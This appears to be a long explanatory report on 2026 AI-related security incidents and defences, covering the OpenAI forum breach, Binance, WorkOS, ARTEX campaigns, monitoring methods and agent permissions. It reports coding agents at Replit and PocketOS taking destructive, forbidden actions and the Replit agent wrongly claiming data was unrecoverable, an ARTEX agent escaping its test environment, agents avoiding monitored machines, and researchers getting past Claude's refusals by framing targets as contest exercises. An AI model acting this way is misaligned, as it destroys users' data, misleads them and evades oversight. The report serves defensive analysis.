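rootxharsh and colleagues write that they compromised several employees' ChatGPT accounts, although the pull request required only one. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026), by contrast, mentions a single employee.

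### What Claude did and what the researchers did

Headlines presented the case as Anthropic's model hacking its maker's main competitor. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, calls that version incomplete, and a list of the steps bears him out:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Chose OpenAI and its forum as the target | The researchers |
| Noticed the unusual handling of HEIC pictures | The researchers |
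| Found the missing correction in libheif | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Wrote an attack that worked on a realistic system | Claude Opus 5 |
| Found the fault in OpenAI's login system | The researchers |
| Opened the pull request | The employee's Codex, on the researchers' orders |
| Decided when to stop, and reported the faults | The researchers |

The hardest technical step was writing the attack. Modern operating systems put a program's data at different places in memory each time it starts, so an attacker can't know in advance where the data will be. Opus 4.8 could exploit the fault only with this protection turned off, and it made no further progress over several sessions. Anthropic released Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July, and the researchers gave it the same problem. Trent reports that Opus 5 produced a working attack in about three hours. That version was for a different type of processor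 from the forum's, but by the next morning there was one for the right type.

The comparison is informal but fairly clean, because the same team gave both models the same problem within two days. It suggests that a new model's release can suddenly change what a skilled team is able to do.

The researchers set each task for Claude and connected the results, so Claude wasn't an attacking agent in this case, unlike CodeWall's agent, which found its own way into Lilli. Claude's safeguards made it refuse to write attacks against live systems, but the researchers got around them by presenting the target as an exercise from a hacking contest. Similar safeguards seem to have hindered the victim of an attack more than they hindered these researchers. Earlier that month, they had stopped Hugging Face's investigators from analysing the commands used against their own company.

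The libheif work expanded to cover Slack, Meta, and GitHub's enterprise software, among others. Trent says that using the models cost less than $3,000 in total. He also relays Hacktron's claim that only Shopify noticed the testing, even though the researchers sent thousands of malformed images and crashed the programs that processed them.

### What the pull request proved

The researchers asked Codex for a harmless edit to a README, a text file that describes a project. The resulting pull request is stronger evidence of write access than anything CodeWall published about McKinsey, BCG or Bain, because it has a number in OpenAI's repository and OpenAI confirmed and fixed the fault that allowed it.

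According to OffSeq's summary, OpenAI's review found limited read access to the details of private repositories and to some commits, but did not confirm any access to Slack messages. This mostly agrees with the researchers' account. They say they avoided learning anything sensitive and describe their access to Slack and email as theoretical. However, commits contain code, so the researchers may have been able to see a little more than their account suggests.

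A pull request only proposes a change, so an intruder would normally need someone to approve it before harmful code could get into one of OpenAI's products. They might get that approval by hiding the harmful change among useful ones. Suppose a pull request tidies up forty lines of the login code and, in one more line, extends the life of new login tokens from one hour to one year. A busy reviewer could easily miss that line, and anyone who then stole a new token could use it for up to a year.

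The pull request would not look out of place either. Hacktron's came from a real colleague's account and was number 1,186,742. GitHub numbers pull requests and issues in a single sequence, so the repository had already had more than a million of them. If one approval is enough, an intruder who controls two employees' accounts could propose a change from one and approve it from the other.

A proposal can do harm even if nobody approves it. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI's own agents had opened a draft pull request at Hugging Face, and the repository's automatic checks ran the code in it.

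Tampering with source code has one disadvantage for an intruder compared with changing a pay figure in BCG's warehouse. The repository keeps every earlier version and records which account made each change. That record would have pointed to an innocent employee until OpenAI knew which accounts the researchers had entered. It could then list every change those accounts had proposed.

### A test that was only partly in scope

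OpenAI pays outsiders who report security flaws through its bug bounty programme. On 1 September it awarded Hacktron $6,500 for the login fault, but commented that the programme "explicitly excluded" testing of the forum. Discourse, a separate company, hosted the forum, so the researchers had also broken into a server that wasn't OpenAI's. Their testing was therefore not fully authorised.

The researchers sent OpenAI their first report between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC on 25 July. They entered the employee's account and opened the pull request between 13:30 and 15:30, when OpenAI already had the report. They say they did this to demonstrate the practical impact, and then stopped all testing.

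The researchers could have shown the login fault on an account of their own, as CodeWall did at Jack & Jill. But that would not have shown that an employee's account led to OpenAI's internal code, which is the most serious part of the finding. Many disclosure policies forbid using a real person's account without permission. The researchers limited the risk by choosing a harmless edit and telling OpenAI about it immediately.

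OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49 the same day, about 14 hours after the first report. It narrowed the tokens' permissions and cancelled the affected tokens and sessions. Discourse had a fix ready by 27 July and began decoding images in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a malicious image can reach.

Trent thinks the reward was far too small, since a criminal buyer might have paid many times as much for a way into OpenAI's code. He has a point about incentives, but companies have never tried to match criminals' prices, and paying more for work outside a programme's scope would encourage people to ignore the scope.

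### How the thieves reached Binance's wallets

The theft from Binance started when one of its engineers, interviewing for a job that didn't exist, downloaded a technical test containing malicious code, according to Binance's initial report as summarised in Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026). Programmers are used to getting technical tests when they apply for jobs, but running one on a work computer that has access to important systems is dangerous.

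Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) reports that the intruders also used a tampered developer tool. They moved from one developer's computer to others and kept control of engineers' machines for months. Then they used an internal AI tool to reach the wallet systems, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

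An exchange keeps its customers' cryptocurrency in wallets, and every payment out of a wallet needs a digital signature made with that wallet's secret key. Customers withdraw money too often for people to approve each payment by hand, so a program approves or rejects them. The intruders reached such a program at Binance, and someone who can make it approve a payment doesn't need to steal the key.

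When an exchange sends cryptocurrency to a thief, the payment is harder to undo than a false record in a database. It goes into a public ledger that the exchange can't edit, and the thief can pass the money on within minutes.

On 29 October the unauthorised withdrawals went on for nearly four hours and came to $6.34 billion:

$6.34 billion ÷ 4 hours ≈ $1.6 billion an hour, or about $26 million a minute

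At that speed, a simple limit would have greatly reduced the loss. If the program had refused to authorise more than $200 million an hour unless a second person agreed, using a computer not connected to the first, the thieves would have taken less than $800 million. Some large customers would have had to wait for their money on busy days, which is presumably why an exchange would hesitate to set the limit low.

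Several earlier controls had failed by then. A stranger's code could run on a computer that gave access to other developers' machines, and the AI tool connected those machines to the wallet systems. Better protection at any of these points might have stopped or slowed the intruders, but the limit on payments would have worked however they got in.

Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance afterwards rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials. By 3 November, Binance counted about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the total, as frozen or intercepted. Makhana Mornings warns that frozen money has not necessarily been returned.

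Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, said the company had replenished 98 per cent of the affected assets, or about $6.2 billion. Even if Binance had recovered all the assets frozen by then, more than half of that sum must have come from elsewhere.

The only AI in the reported sequence of events is Binance's own, and no autonomous attacking agent is known to have planned or carried out this theft. Makhana Mornings says Binance's report does not establish that one did. The report is preliminary, and an independent review is still to come. The FBI blamed North Korea, whose hackers have used false job offers for years.

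### What one session with an assistant contains

Consider an engineer who uses four services at work: one for code, one for messages, one for email and one for shared files. Each has its own login. Suppose an intruder has a one in five chance of stealing any given login, and that success with one doesn't help with the others. The chance of getting all four is then:

(1/5)⁴ = 1/625

Suppose the engineer connects an AI assistant to all four services. If the assistant's account is as hard to steal as the others, an intruder who steals one of the five accounts has a one in five chance of getting into all four services.

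The difference is smaller in practice than in these numbers, because real logins are seldom independent. Many companies let staff reach all their services through a single login, so an intruder who steals it can reach them all too. But companies usually guard that login carefully, for instance by requiring a code from the employee's phone when someone logs in from a new computer. An assistant's connections can bypass that check, because the engineer enters the code once, when setting up the connection, and the service then gives the assistant a token that works without the engineer being there.

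*用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了”*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists GitHub, Slack, Outlook, Gmail and Google Drive among the services that users can connect to ChatGPT or Codex. It describes the AI account as a hub for permissions and recommends that companies protect it as carefully as an administrator's account. That seems right, though many employees probably think of their ChatGPT account as a place to ask questions.

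An assistant also saves an intruder from having to learn how a company works. Someone who breaks into an unfamiliar company's messages may spend days finding out which project matters and who runs it. If they can use the assistant, they can ask it where the wallet team keeps its setup instructions, or who can approve a payment, and get an answer in seconds. As at Jack & Jill, an intruder who is logged in doesn't have to trick the assistant.

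How much an intruder gains depends on what they already had. At OpenAI, the researchers controlled a forum server and had some tokens, but they did not have access to an employee's computer or GitHub password. The Codex connection was therefore the only link between the forum and the internal code on the route they took. If the employee had never connected Codex to GitHub, the researchers would have got the employee's chats but no code.

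The thieves at Binance already controlled engineers' computers, which can let an intruder read an engineer's messages, copy saved passwords and use any service the engineer is logged in to. An assistant with only the engineer's own permissions would make the intruder's work faster and easier but add little new access. If the assistant works through a shared service account, it can have much wider permissions than any one engineer, as the database accounts at BCG and Bain did. It would then give an intruder access that no single engineer's computer could provide.

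This difference also affects what a company should fix. Narrower login tokens closed the route from OpenAI's forum because the researchers could no longer enter the accounts, but they would not stop an intruder who already has an engineer's access. To protect against that intruder, a company can keep its assistants away from anything that moves money, or require another person's approval for it. Shorter-lived and narrower permissions would also help in both cases.

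### Whether Binance's own AI was the important part

The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* is an interview with the security executive Ori Segal. He argues that Binance's own AI tool was the new element in the theft, because the other steps needed no AI.

He is right about what was new. People posing as recruiters sent the technical test, and the rest of the preparation relied on tampered software and patience. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, after breaking into the computer of a developer at the company that made Bybit's wallet software. The FBI blamed North Korea for that theft too, and nobody reported that an AI assistant had helped.

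But the Bybit theft also suggests that the AI tool may not have been decisive. Intruders who had spent months on engineers' computers at Binance might well have reached the wallet systems without it. They would probably have taken longer and failed more often, and each failed attempt could have exposed them. The tool mattered more if it had a service account with access that no engineer had, because the thieves might not have reached those systems without it.

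The headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) blames employees for "vibe coding", or building software by telling an AI what to write. This puts too much weight on AI, because a malicious job test works equally well on an engineer who writes code by hand, and a theft with this many steps doesn't have a single cause.

Segal's point holds up better as advice about where to look for weaknesses. The researchers who broke into OpenAI had a capable model, but they got from a help forum to its internal code through a login token with too many permissions and a connection that an employee had set up for convenience. Even if Binance's intruders had used no AI, the company would still have needed to know what its own assistant could access. A company that reads about AI-assisted hacking may instead spend its money on defences against clever attacking agents.

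## WorkOS: five days undetected, and what monitoring can catch

WorkOS sells login and user management software to other software companies. On 30 October 2026, the day after the theft from Binance, a WorkOS employee noticed unusually heavy use of one of the company's systems. By then, an attacking agent had finished copying customer records out of an internal sales tool, which it had first entered on 25 October.

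WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), a bulletin published on 2 November, described the intrusion as part of a rise in attacks by AI agents. Four days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributed it to an accident. A security researcher had been running benchmark tests with ARTEX, a tool whose AI agents plan and carry out attacks, and one agent had left its test environment and reached WorkOS. The researcher contacted the company after the first bulletin and supplied timestamps and details of the requests. An outside forensics firm matched these with WorkOS's logs, which supports the researcher's account.

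Like an AI platform, the sales tool was attractive to an intruder because anyone who got in could read data from several sources. It combined data from the customer relationship management system (CRM), where a company keeps its contacts and sales history, with customer support data and customer messages.

### Four gaps in one tool

WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger standard protections. This tool was still on the old platform, and the company names four gaps in its defences.

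The tool should have been reachable only from inside the company, but loose access rules left its endpoints open to the internet. Unlike BCG's open query tool, these endpoints required a credential, but they accepted a weak one meant for developers working on their own computers. Developers often choose easily guessed credentials at that stage because there is no real data to protect. The agent logged in with this credential, which nothing had kept out of the live tool, much as a test mode had reached the live platform at Jack & Jill.

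The agent needed both of these gaps to get in. Once inside, it could extract records as fast as the tool could supply them, because there was no rate limit, a cap on how much an account can request in a given time. Weak monitoring kept the intrusion hidden until an employee noticed it while looking at a connected system rather than the tool itself. WorkOS traced a surge of CRM queries to the tool, closed public access the same day and replaced the credentials for the connected services by 31 October.

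The agent's first login may have been easier to catch than the bulk copying. A live system should never receive a development credential, so a company can set an alarm that goes off the first time one is used there. An alarm based on volume would probably have missed the activity on 25 October if the agent made only a few requests that day. WorkOS doesn't say how many it made, or why five days passed before the copying.

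*ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) reports that WorkOS has since blocked internet access to all its internally developed tools and now runs ARTEX against its own systems to look for exposed ones.

### What copied sales records are good for

The reported harm was that data was copied. Staff used the tool to "look up and manage" accounts, so it may also have been able to change records, but neither bulletin mentions write access or altered data.

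The agent obtained names, phone numbers, job titles, and summaries of sales calls, support discussions and customers' Slack conversations. It also obtained information about how customers used WorkOS's products, including whether their connections were working properly. A criminal could combine these to write a very convincing fake email. For example, if the records showed that a customer's link to its staff directory had been failing since Tuesday, and that an engineer called Priya had complained to support about it, the email could mention her complaint and offer a login page to fix the link. If she entered her password, the criminal could gain write access at her company without ever having had it at WorkOS.

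WorkOS warned customers about this kind of fraud. The researcher has since said that they deleted the data and shared it with nobody. There is no obvious reason to doubt this, but WorkOS can't verify it from its logs, which can show that records left but not what happened to them afterwards.

### How ARTEX spread among attackers

A GitHub user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on 26 July 2026 for authorised security testing. The operator sets a goal and the agents work out the steps. According to Zorz, attackers started using it within weeks. On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike reported that someone had used it to breach a South Korean finance company. Autumn-27 denied involvement and closed the source code, but by then people had made more than 12,000 copies.

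Some attackers use ARTEX to search GitHub for passwords and keys that programmers have published by mistake. The agents try what they find and use the ones that still work to break into accounts. In one case that Microsoft described, an agent went from searching GitHub to stealing data in five minutes. Zorz also reports that Storm-0940, a group Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX to try to log in to more than 2,250 tenants, which are organisations' separate areas on a shared cloud service.

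CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a spying campaign that used the same tool. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a hacking group linked to China. In the 11 days from 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Many were foreign ministries or other government bodies.

*ARTEX* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a successful break-in at nine organisations. At twelve or more other targets, the agents guessed passwords or scanned for credentials. The headline of *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) gives the number of compromised targets as 140. The figures of nine and 140 may count different things, and nine is the safer minimum.

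CrowdStrike got much of its evidence because the attackers were careless. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the server controlling their agents intermittently exposed its tools, target lists and records of the agents' work. It also notes that no victim or government had confirmed the findings. A person steered the agents at important points, so the campaign was less autonomous than the attack on Hugging Face.

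### How much agent-driven attacks have increased

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports its main findings. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. ARTEX was the most prominent tool, and five others were in use. The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected endpoint that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

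That is a fair description of WorkOS's sales tool. The NCSC sees many incidents that never become public, so its judgement is more useful than a count of news stories, but it gave no figures for the size of the rise. Three weeks earlier, its chief executive had predicted an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in step with the number of newly discovered flaws.

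Published cases also suggest that attacks by AI agents are growing. Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its AI to target about 30 organisations in September 2025 (cited in a letter by US senators Hassan and Ernst, 2025). Anthropic called this the first documented large-scale attack carried out largely without people. A year later, Vapor Panda targeted more than six times as many organisations in 11 days. However, two campaigns by different groups are too few to establish a trend, and security companies now look much harder for attacking agents than they did in 2025.

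The WorkOS breach shows how such counts can mislead. On 4 November, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) grouped WorkOS with other companies under a summary about hackers. Two days later, it emerged that a researcher had caused the breach by accident. The data still left the company, but the case is evidence that agents are easy to lose control of, not that more criminals are using them.

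### Noticing a copy while it is happening

To copy a database, an intruder has to read a lot of records, and monitoring can look for that. A rate limit makes the copying slower. Suppose a sales tool holds 500,000 customer records, each request returns up to 100 of them, and an agent can make 20 requests a second. The time it needs depends on the limit for the account it is using:

| Limit for one account | Time to copy 500,000 records |
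|---|---|
| None | About 4 minutes |
| 60 requests a minute | 83 minutes |
| 2,000 records an hour | About 10 days |
| 500 records a day | 2 years and 9 months |

A limit on requests does fairly little here, because each request can return a hundred records. A limit on records works better. In five days, an agent under the hourly limit could still take 240,000 records, almost half the database, whereas under the daily limit it would get 2,500. Slowing an intruder only helps if someone notices in the meantime. A salesperson who opens a few dozen accounts a day would never reach the daily limit of 500, but someone preparing a mailing list would, so the company would need a separate, approved way to export large numbers of records.

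An intruder with ten accounts can copy ten times as fast, so the tool also needs a limit on its total output. No limit of this kind protects against an intruder who wants only the records of the fifty largest customers.

Monitoring can also compare an account's activity with its past activity. If a salesperson's account usually opens 40 records a day and suddenly opens 450 a day for a week, it stays under the daily limit but is clearly behaving differently. A shared service account hides this change. If 200 salespeople use the tool through one account, they open about 8,000 records a day, and another 450 adds less than 6 per cent. The connected system can track only the combined number unless the tool passes on each user's identity.

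Speed is another clue. *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (bangkokbiznews, 2026) reports that Vapor Panda ran more than 1,500 commands an hour, 37 times what a person would manage. That rate would stand out at a single company, but spread evenly over 200 organisations it is only about eight commands an hour at each. A company's own agents also work quickly, so a system that flagged anything faster than a human would constantly raise false alarms.

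#### Records and credentials that nobody should touch

A company can add invented customers to its database and set an alarm for any query that returns one. Staff have no reason to look up these decoys, so the company doesn't have to decide how much activity is too much. It does have to exempt its nightly backups and other programs that read everything, so an intruder who takes over one of those programs can copy the decoys without setting off the alarm.

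The chance of catching a partial copy is easy to estimate. If there are 20 decoys scattered through the database and an intruder copies a random tenth of it, the chance that the copy includes at least one decoy is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If the intruder copies only one record in a hundred, the chance falls to 18 per cent. It is lower still if the intruder looks up particular customers by name, because they would have to search for one who doesn't exist.

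Decoy credentials work particularly well against attacking agents. A company can leave a fake key in a settings file or code repository, and any attempt to use it sends an alert. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face searched settings files for passwords and tried them, and the ARTEX agents in Microsoft's report did much the same with keys from GitHub. An agent that tests every key it finds will eventually test a fake one. A careful operator could tell the agents to avoid suspicious keys, but the agents would then miss some real ones too. Decoys may not catch an intruder who gets in with a guessed password, as at WorkOS, because that intruder may never look for keys.

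A decoy file can also help tell an agent from a person. The file might contain an instruction to request a certain web address, which a human intruder would probably ignore but a language model might follow. This defensive use of prompt injection isn't reliable, because a model may refuse the instruction and a curious person may follow it.

#### Cutting the account off automatically

None of these alarms would have helped against a five-minute theft if a person had to read the alert, decide it was real and find the right account to block. The system would have to suspend the account automatically and let a person investigate afterwards.

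Automatic suspension will sometimes block honest staff. If 200 people use the tool and each does something unusual enough to trigger a suspension on one working day in a thousand, there would be about one false alarm a week. That is tolerable if a colleague can restore the account in ten minutes. Suspending a service account would shut out everyone who uses the tool, so companies are reluctant to let a program do that. Temporarily slowing the account is a reasonable compromise, since the tool stays usable while someone checks.

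### Noticing a single change

An intruder can change a system prompt with just one command, while copying a database takes thousands of requests. Rate limits and volume alarms are therefore almost useless against careful tampering. To catch tampering, the company has to record changes and compare them with the ones it expected.

#### Logs that the writer can't alter

A database audit log can record every change with the account, the time, and the old and new values. The database should send each entry immediately to a separate server, using an account that can add entries but not edit or delete them. An intruder who takes over the database can still stop it from sending new entries, but can't erase those already sent, and it is suspicious if a busy database suddenly stops sending entries.

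Such a log would probably have settled the dispute over whether a changed prompt in McKinsey's Lilli would leave a trace, but it would not expose every malicious change. If all changes go through one service account, the log shows that account's name for every change, legitimate or malicious. If an intruder uses the account of an employee who is allowed to edit prompts, the entry looks normal. A log also helps only if somebody reads it or writes a rule that flags the entries worth reading.

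For a data warehouse like BCG's, the rule could use the timing of normal updates. Suppose a vendor's new salary data arrives every night between 2 and 3 a.m. through a dedicated account. A change to a Warsaw salary at 2:10 p.m., from the account behind a web endpoint, would stand out among millions of routine changes. But the rule would miss a change made at 2:30 a.m. through the vendor's account.

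#### Keeping earlier versions

Version history keeps the old value whenever someone changes a record, which helps mostly after an alarm. Staff can then see, for example, that a salary was 120,000 złoty until 3 March and 105,000 after that, restore the right figure, and look for reports that used the wrong one. With backups alone, they would have to open one copy after another to find the day the number changed.

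Version history does not tell staff which changes were wrong. It also takes up storage, so companies often delete old versions after a month or so. If an intruder's change goes unnoticed until then, staff will have no earlier version to compare it with. The account that edits records should not be able to delete their history, for the same reason that it shouldn't be able to edit the log.

#### Checking a prompt against an approved hash

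System prompts change rarely, so a company can check them more strictly. When it approves a prompt, it calculates the prompt's hash, which is another name for the digest that Hugging Face used to check its software packages. A separate program regularly recalculates the hash of the live prompt to check that it still matches.

Suppose the approved prompt is just the word "hello". SHA-256, a widely used hashing method, turns it into 64 characters beginning with 2cf24dba. If an intruder changes the prompt in the database to "Hello", the checking program gets a hash beginning with 185f8db3 and raises an alarm because the two don't match. The check works the same way for a prompt as long as the 18,621-character one at Bain.

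The more often the program checks, the fewer people get a bad answer. At Lilli's estimated 16,700 answers a day, a change that went unnoticed for five days could affect up to 83,500 answers. If the program checked every five minutes, the limit would be about 58. The platform could also calculate the hash each time it loads the prompt, which takes a tiny fraction of a second, and refuse to answer if the hash is wrong. If it saved the hash with each answer in the chat log, the company could later find and correct every answer written under the altered prompt.

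As with software packages, the company has to keep the approved hash where the platform's service account can't change it. If the platform adds the date or the user's name to the prompt, the company can hash just the part that stays the same. The check doesn't cover documents or business data, so it would miss an altered passage in the search index.

A change that goes through the normal approval process gets a new approved hash, even if the request came from a stolen account. The hash shows that somebody approved the live prompt, but a second person still has to read the new version to judge whether it is good.

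### How well monitoring has worked against agents

Four days before WorkOS noticed its intruder, a months-old security company called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) says in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic’s Business Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the test took place under Anthropic's disclosure programme. The agents used flaws in sales, HR and IT software from other companies. Cathedral says they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems but said the agents never reached customers' conversations, its source code or its models.

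*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. That is compatible with Cathedral's figure of 12 hours if it covers only the successful part. Each side has a reason to tell the story its own way, since Cathedral sells security and investors have valued it at $1.4 billion, while Anthropic would like the breach to look small.

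Anthropic's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access "the same day". This is better than what happened at WorkOS, but it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic doesn't say whether the alert came before the agents read the salary data, or how much activity its monitoring missed. "The same day" could mean the day of the alert or the day of Cathedral's report, and if it was the day of the report, the alert may not have stopped anything.

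At Hugging Face, an AI system for sorting alerts picked up signs of the intrusion but did not get the team to respond at the weekend. At WorkOS, a person noticed the intrusion after monitoring had missed it. None of these cases is an experiment. Together they probably make monitoring look better than it is, because a company can only describe an intrusion it eventually discovered, and nobody knows how many databases have been copied unnoticed.

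Martin reports that the NCSC considers current attack tools noisy and easy to detect because they try everything, though it warns that later tools may be built for stealth. WorkOS's five days without detection are consistent with this view. The copying was noisy enough for an employee to notice it without an alarm, but nobody was watching the tool itself.

Some attacking agents already try to avoid detection. According to *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026), the agents in Vapor Panda's campaign deliberately avoided machines that ran security monitoring software. Better alarms on the machines a company already monitors won't help much against such agents, so the company should first find out which machines it doesn't monitor. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to assume that someone will get in and to monitor their networks for suspicious behaviour. For a company in WorkOS's position, that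 monitoring has to include old tools that are waiting to move to a safer platform, because they may hold the same customer data as the new ones.

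## Replit's deleted database, and least privilege for agents

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database. The agent had permission to delete it, and no intruder was involved. An alarm would have come only after the data was gone.

The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. He was trying out the agent and posting about it on social media. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change the live system. The agent had also been explicitly told not to proceed without human approval. The freeze evidently existed only as an instruction, because the database still accepted the agent's commands.

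When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked when queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model composes such explanations afterwards and they may be plausible without being true. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it himself, and later said he should have challenged the agent's answer.

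Until then, apps built on Replit had used a single database for both development and live customer data, according to the company's announcement, which PulseAugur reproduces. An agent testing a change was therefore working on real records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised separate databases, better recovery, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separate databases were soon available in a test version, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

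According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but not the production one. It reads live data through a read replica, an up-to-date copy that it cannot change. If the agent deletes a column during development, the live database loses that column only when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. A user who removes a whole production database by mistake has seven days to ask for it back.

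The agent's mistakes can still damage live data, because the agent writes the code for the published app, which needs write access. Suppose the owner asks for a routine that deletes customers who have been inactive for ten years, and the agent writes "one year" instead. Once published, the app will use its own permissions to delete customers the owner meant to keep, so somebody still has to review the code.

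### A token that could do more than its owner knew

A similar deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the company's system, when it ran into a credential problem, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the production database.

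Unlike Lemkin, PocketOS had a separate test environment, but the agent found a token for the live system in a file unrelated to its task. The Daily WTF quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as saying that the company had created this token only to add and remove custom web addresses and had no idea it could also delete data. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

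Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, agrees with most of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the token had the widest access Railway offers, and that the narrower options were not obvious when creating one. He says Railway recovered all the data. Crane had reported that the backups were gone too, but Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps further backups elsewhere.

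A Railway token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project. Railway also lets users grant specific permissions to an outside app. A project token would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but it could presumably still have deleted the database in the project it covered. The three token types limit where a token works, but PocketOS needed to limit which actions it could take.

Users could undo the same deletion for 48 hours if they made it in Railway's dashboard, but it took effect immediately through the endpoint that the agent used. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that endpoint and to the deletion of backups. This is a good fix because it works even if another customer chooses the wrong token.

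### An impersonation flaw made worse by an agent

An agent with too many permissions is also useful to an intruder. ServiceNow sells a platform where employees order equipment, report IT problems and ask a chatbot for help. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that someone without a login could impersonate any user on the platform. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10.

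AppOmni traces the impersonation to two mistakes in how outside AI agents connected to the platform. ServiceNow had given every customer's system the same secret, and anyone who presented it could claim to be a user by supplying that user's email address. Jack & Jill had made a similar mistake by accepting unverified email addresses.

By themselves, these mistakes posed a risk that AppOmni calls "relatively minimal". An intruder could send messages in an administrator's name, and perhaps persuade support staff to act on them, but the replies went to an address the intruder didn't control.

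An example agent that ServiceNow supplied with its AI software made the flaw far more serious because it could create records in any table, including those that list users and their roles. Costello showed that someone posing as an administrator could get the agent to create a new account with full administrator rights, then log in to that account normally. If the agent had been able to create only support tickets, the intruder could have filed false tickets but not taken over the platform.

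ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week of AppOmni's report and removed the agent. It told customers it had no evidence of exploitation, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. ServiceNow publicly classified the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes the agent better than the impersonation, which resulted from a failure to check who was calling.

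### Limits at each step of a request

Suppose a company's purchasing department has an assistant that can search contracts and email suppliers. The company can restrict it in several ways:

| What the company limits | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools the assistant sees | It can search contracts and send email, but has no tool for deleting anything |
| Tools it may call at this step | It can send an email only after the employee confirms the recipient |
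| Arguments | It can write only to addresses on the supplier list |
| Rows | It can open only the employee's own department's contracts |
| Time | Its permission to send email expires after ten minutes |
| Person it acts for | Each request carries the employee's identity, and the contracts system checks that person's rights |

Each limit blocks something the others allow. An assistant limited to the right tools can still email the wrong person, and one allowed to email only suppliers can still send a supplier another department's contract. A time limit protects against forgotten credentials. If PocketOS's token had expired after ten minutes, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it in that file.

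Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, concentrate on which tools the model sees. An agent that only has to summarise an email doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting. Their system hides such tools until the task requires one and a trusted source has confirmed the necessary condition, such as the recipient's address. It also compares different ways of reaching the goal:

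score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A harmless step has a risk of 0, a reversible change 1, and an irreversible or externally visible action 4. The company chooses λ based on how cautious it wants to be, and the system picks the route with the lowest score. At the default λ of 2, a one-step deletion scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. A four-step route with three harmless steps and one reversible change scores 4 + 2 × 1 = 6, so the system picks it despite the extra steps.

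In tests with seven models, the method hid unauthorised high-risk tools from the models, and planted instructions could not trigger them. The protection failed when text from an email could set the "recipient confirmed" condition. Iyer and Babu also say that their method doesn't stop an agent from passing bad arguments to a permitted tool, so the tool has to check those separately.

Checking calls one at a time can also miss damage that builds up. An assistant allowed to approve refunds of up to €100 without asking could approve 500 in one night, a total of €50,000, without breaking a rule. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on such accumulated actions one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. A daily limit is a simple remedy when the harm is a sum of money, but it is much harder to set one for harmless-looking facts that reveal something confidential when an agent combines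 them.

### Separate database roles for a company assistant

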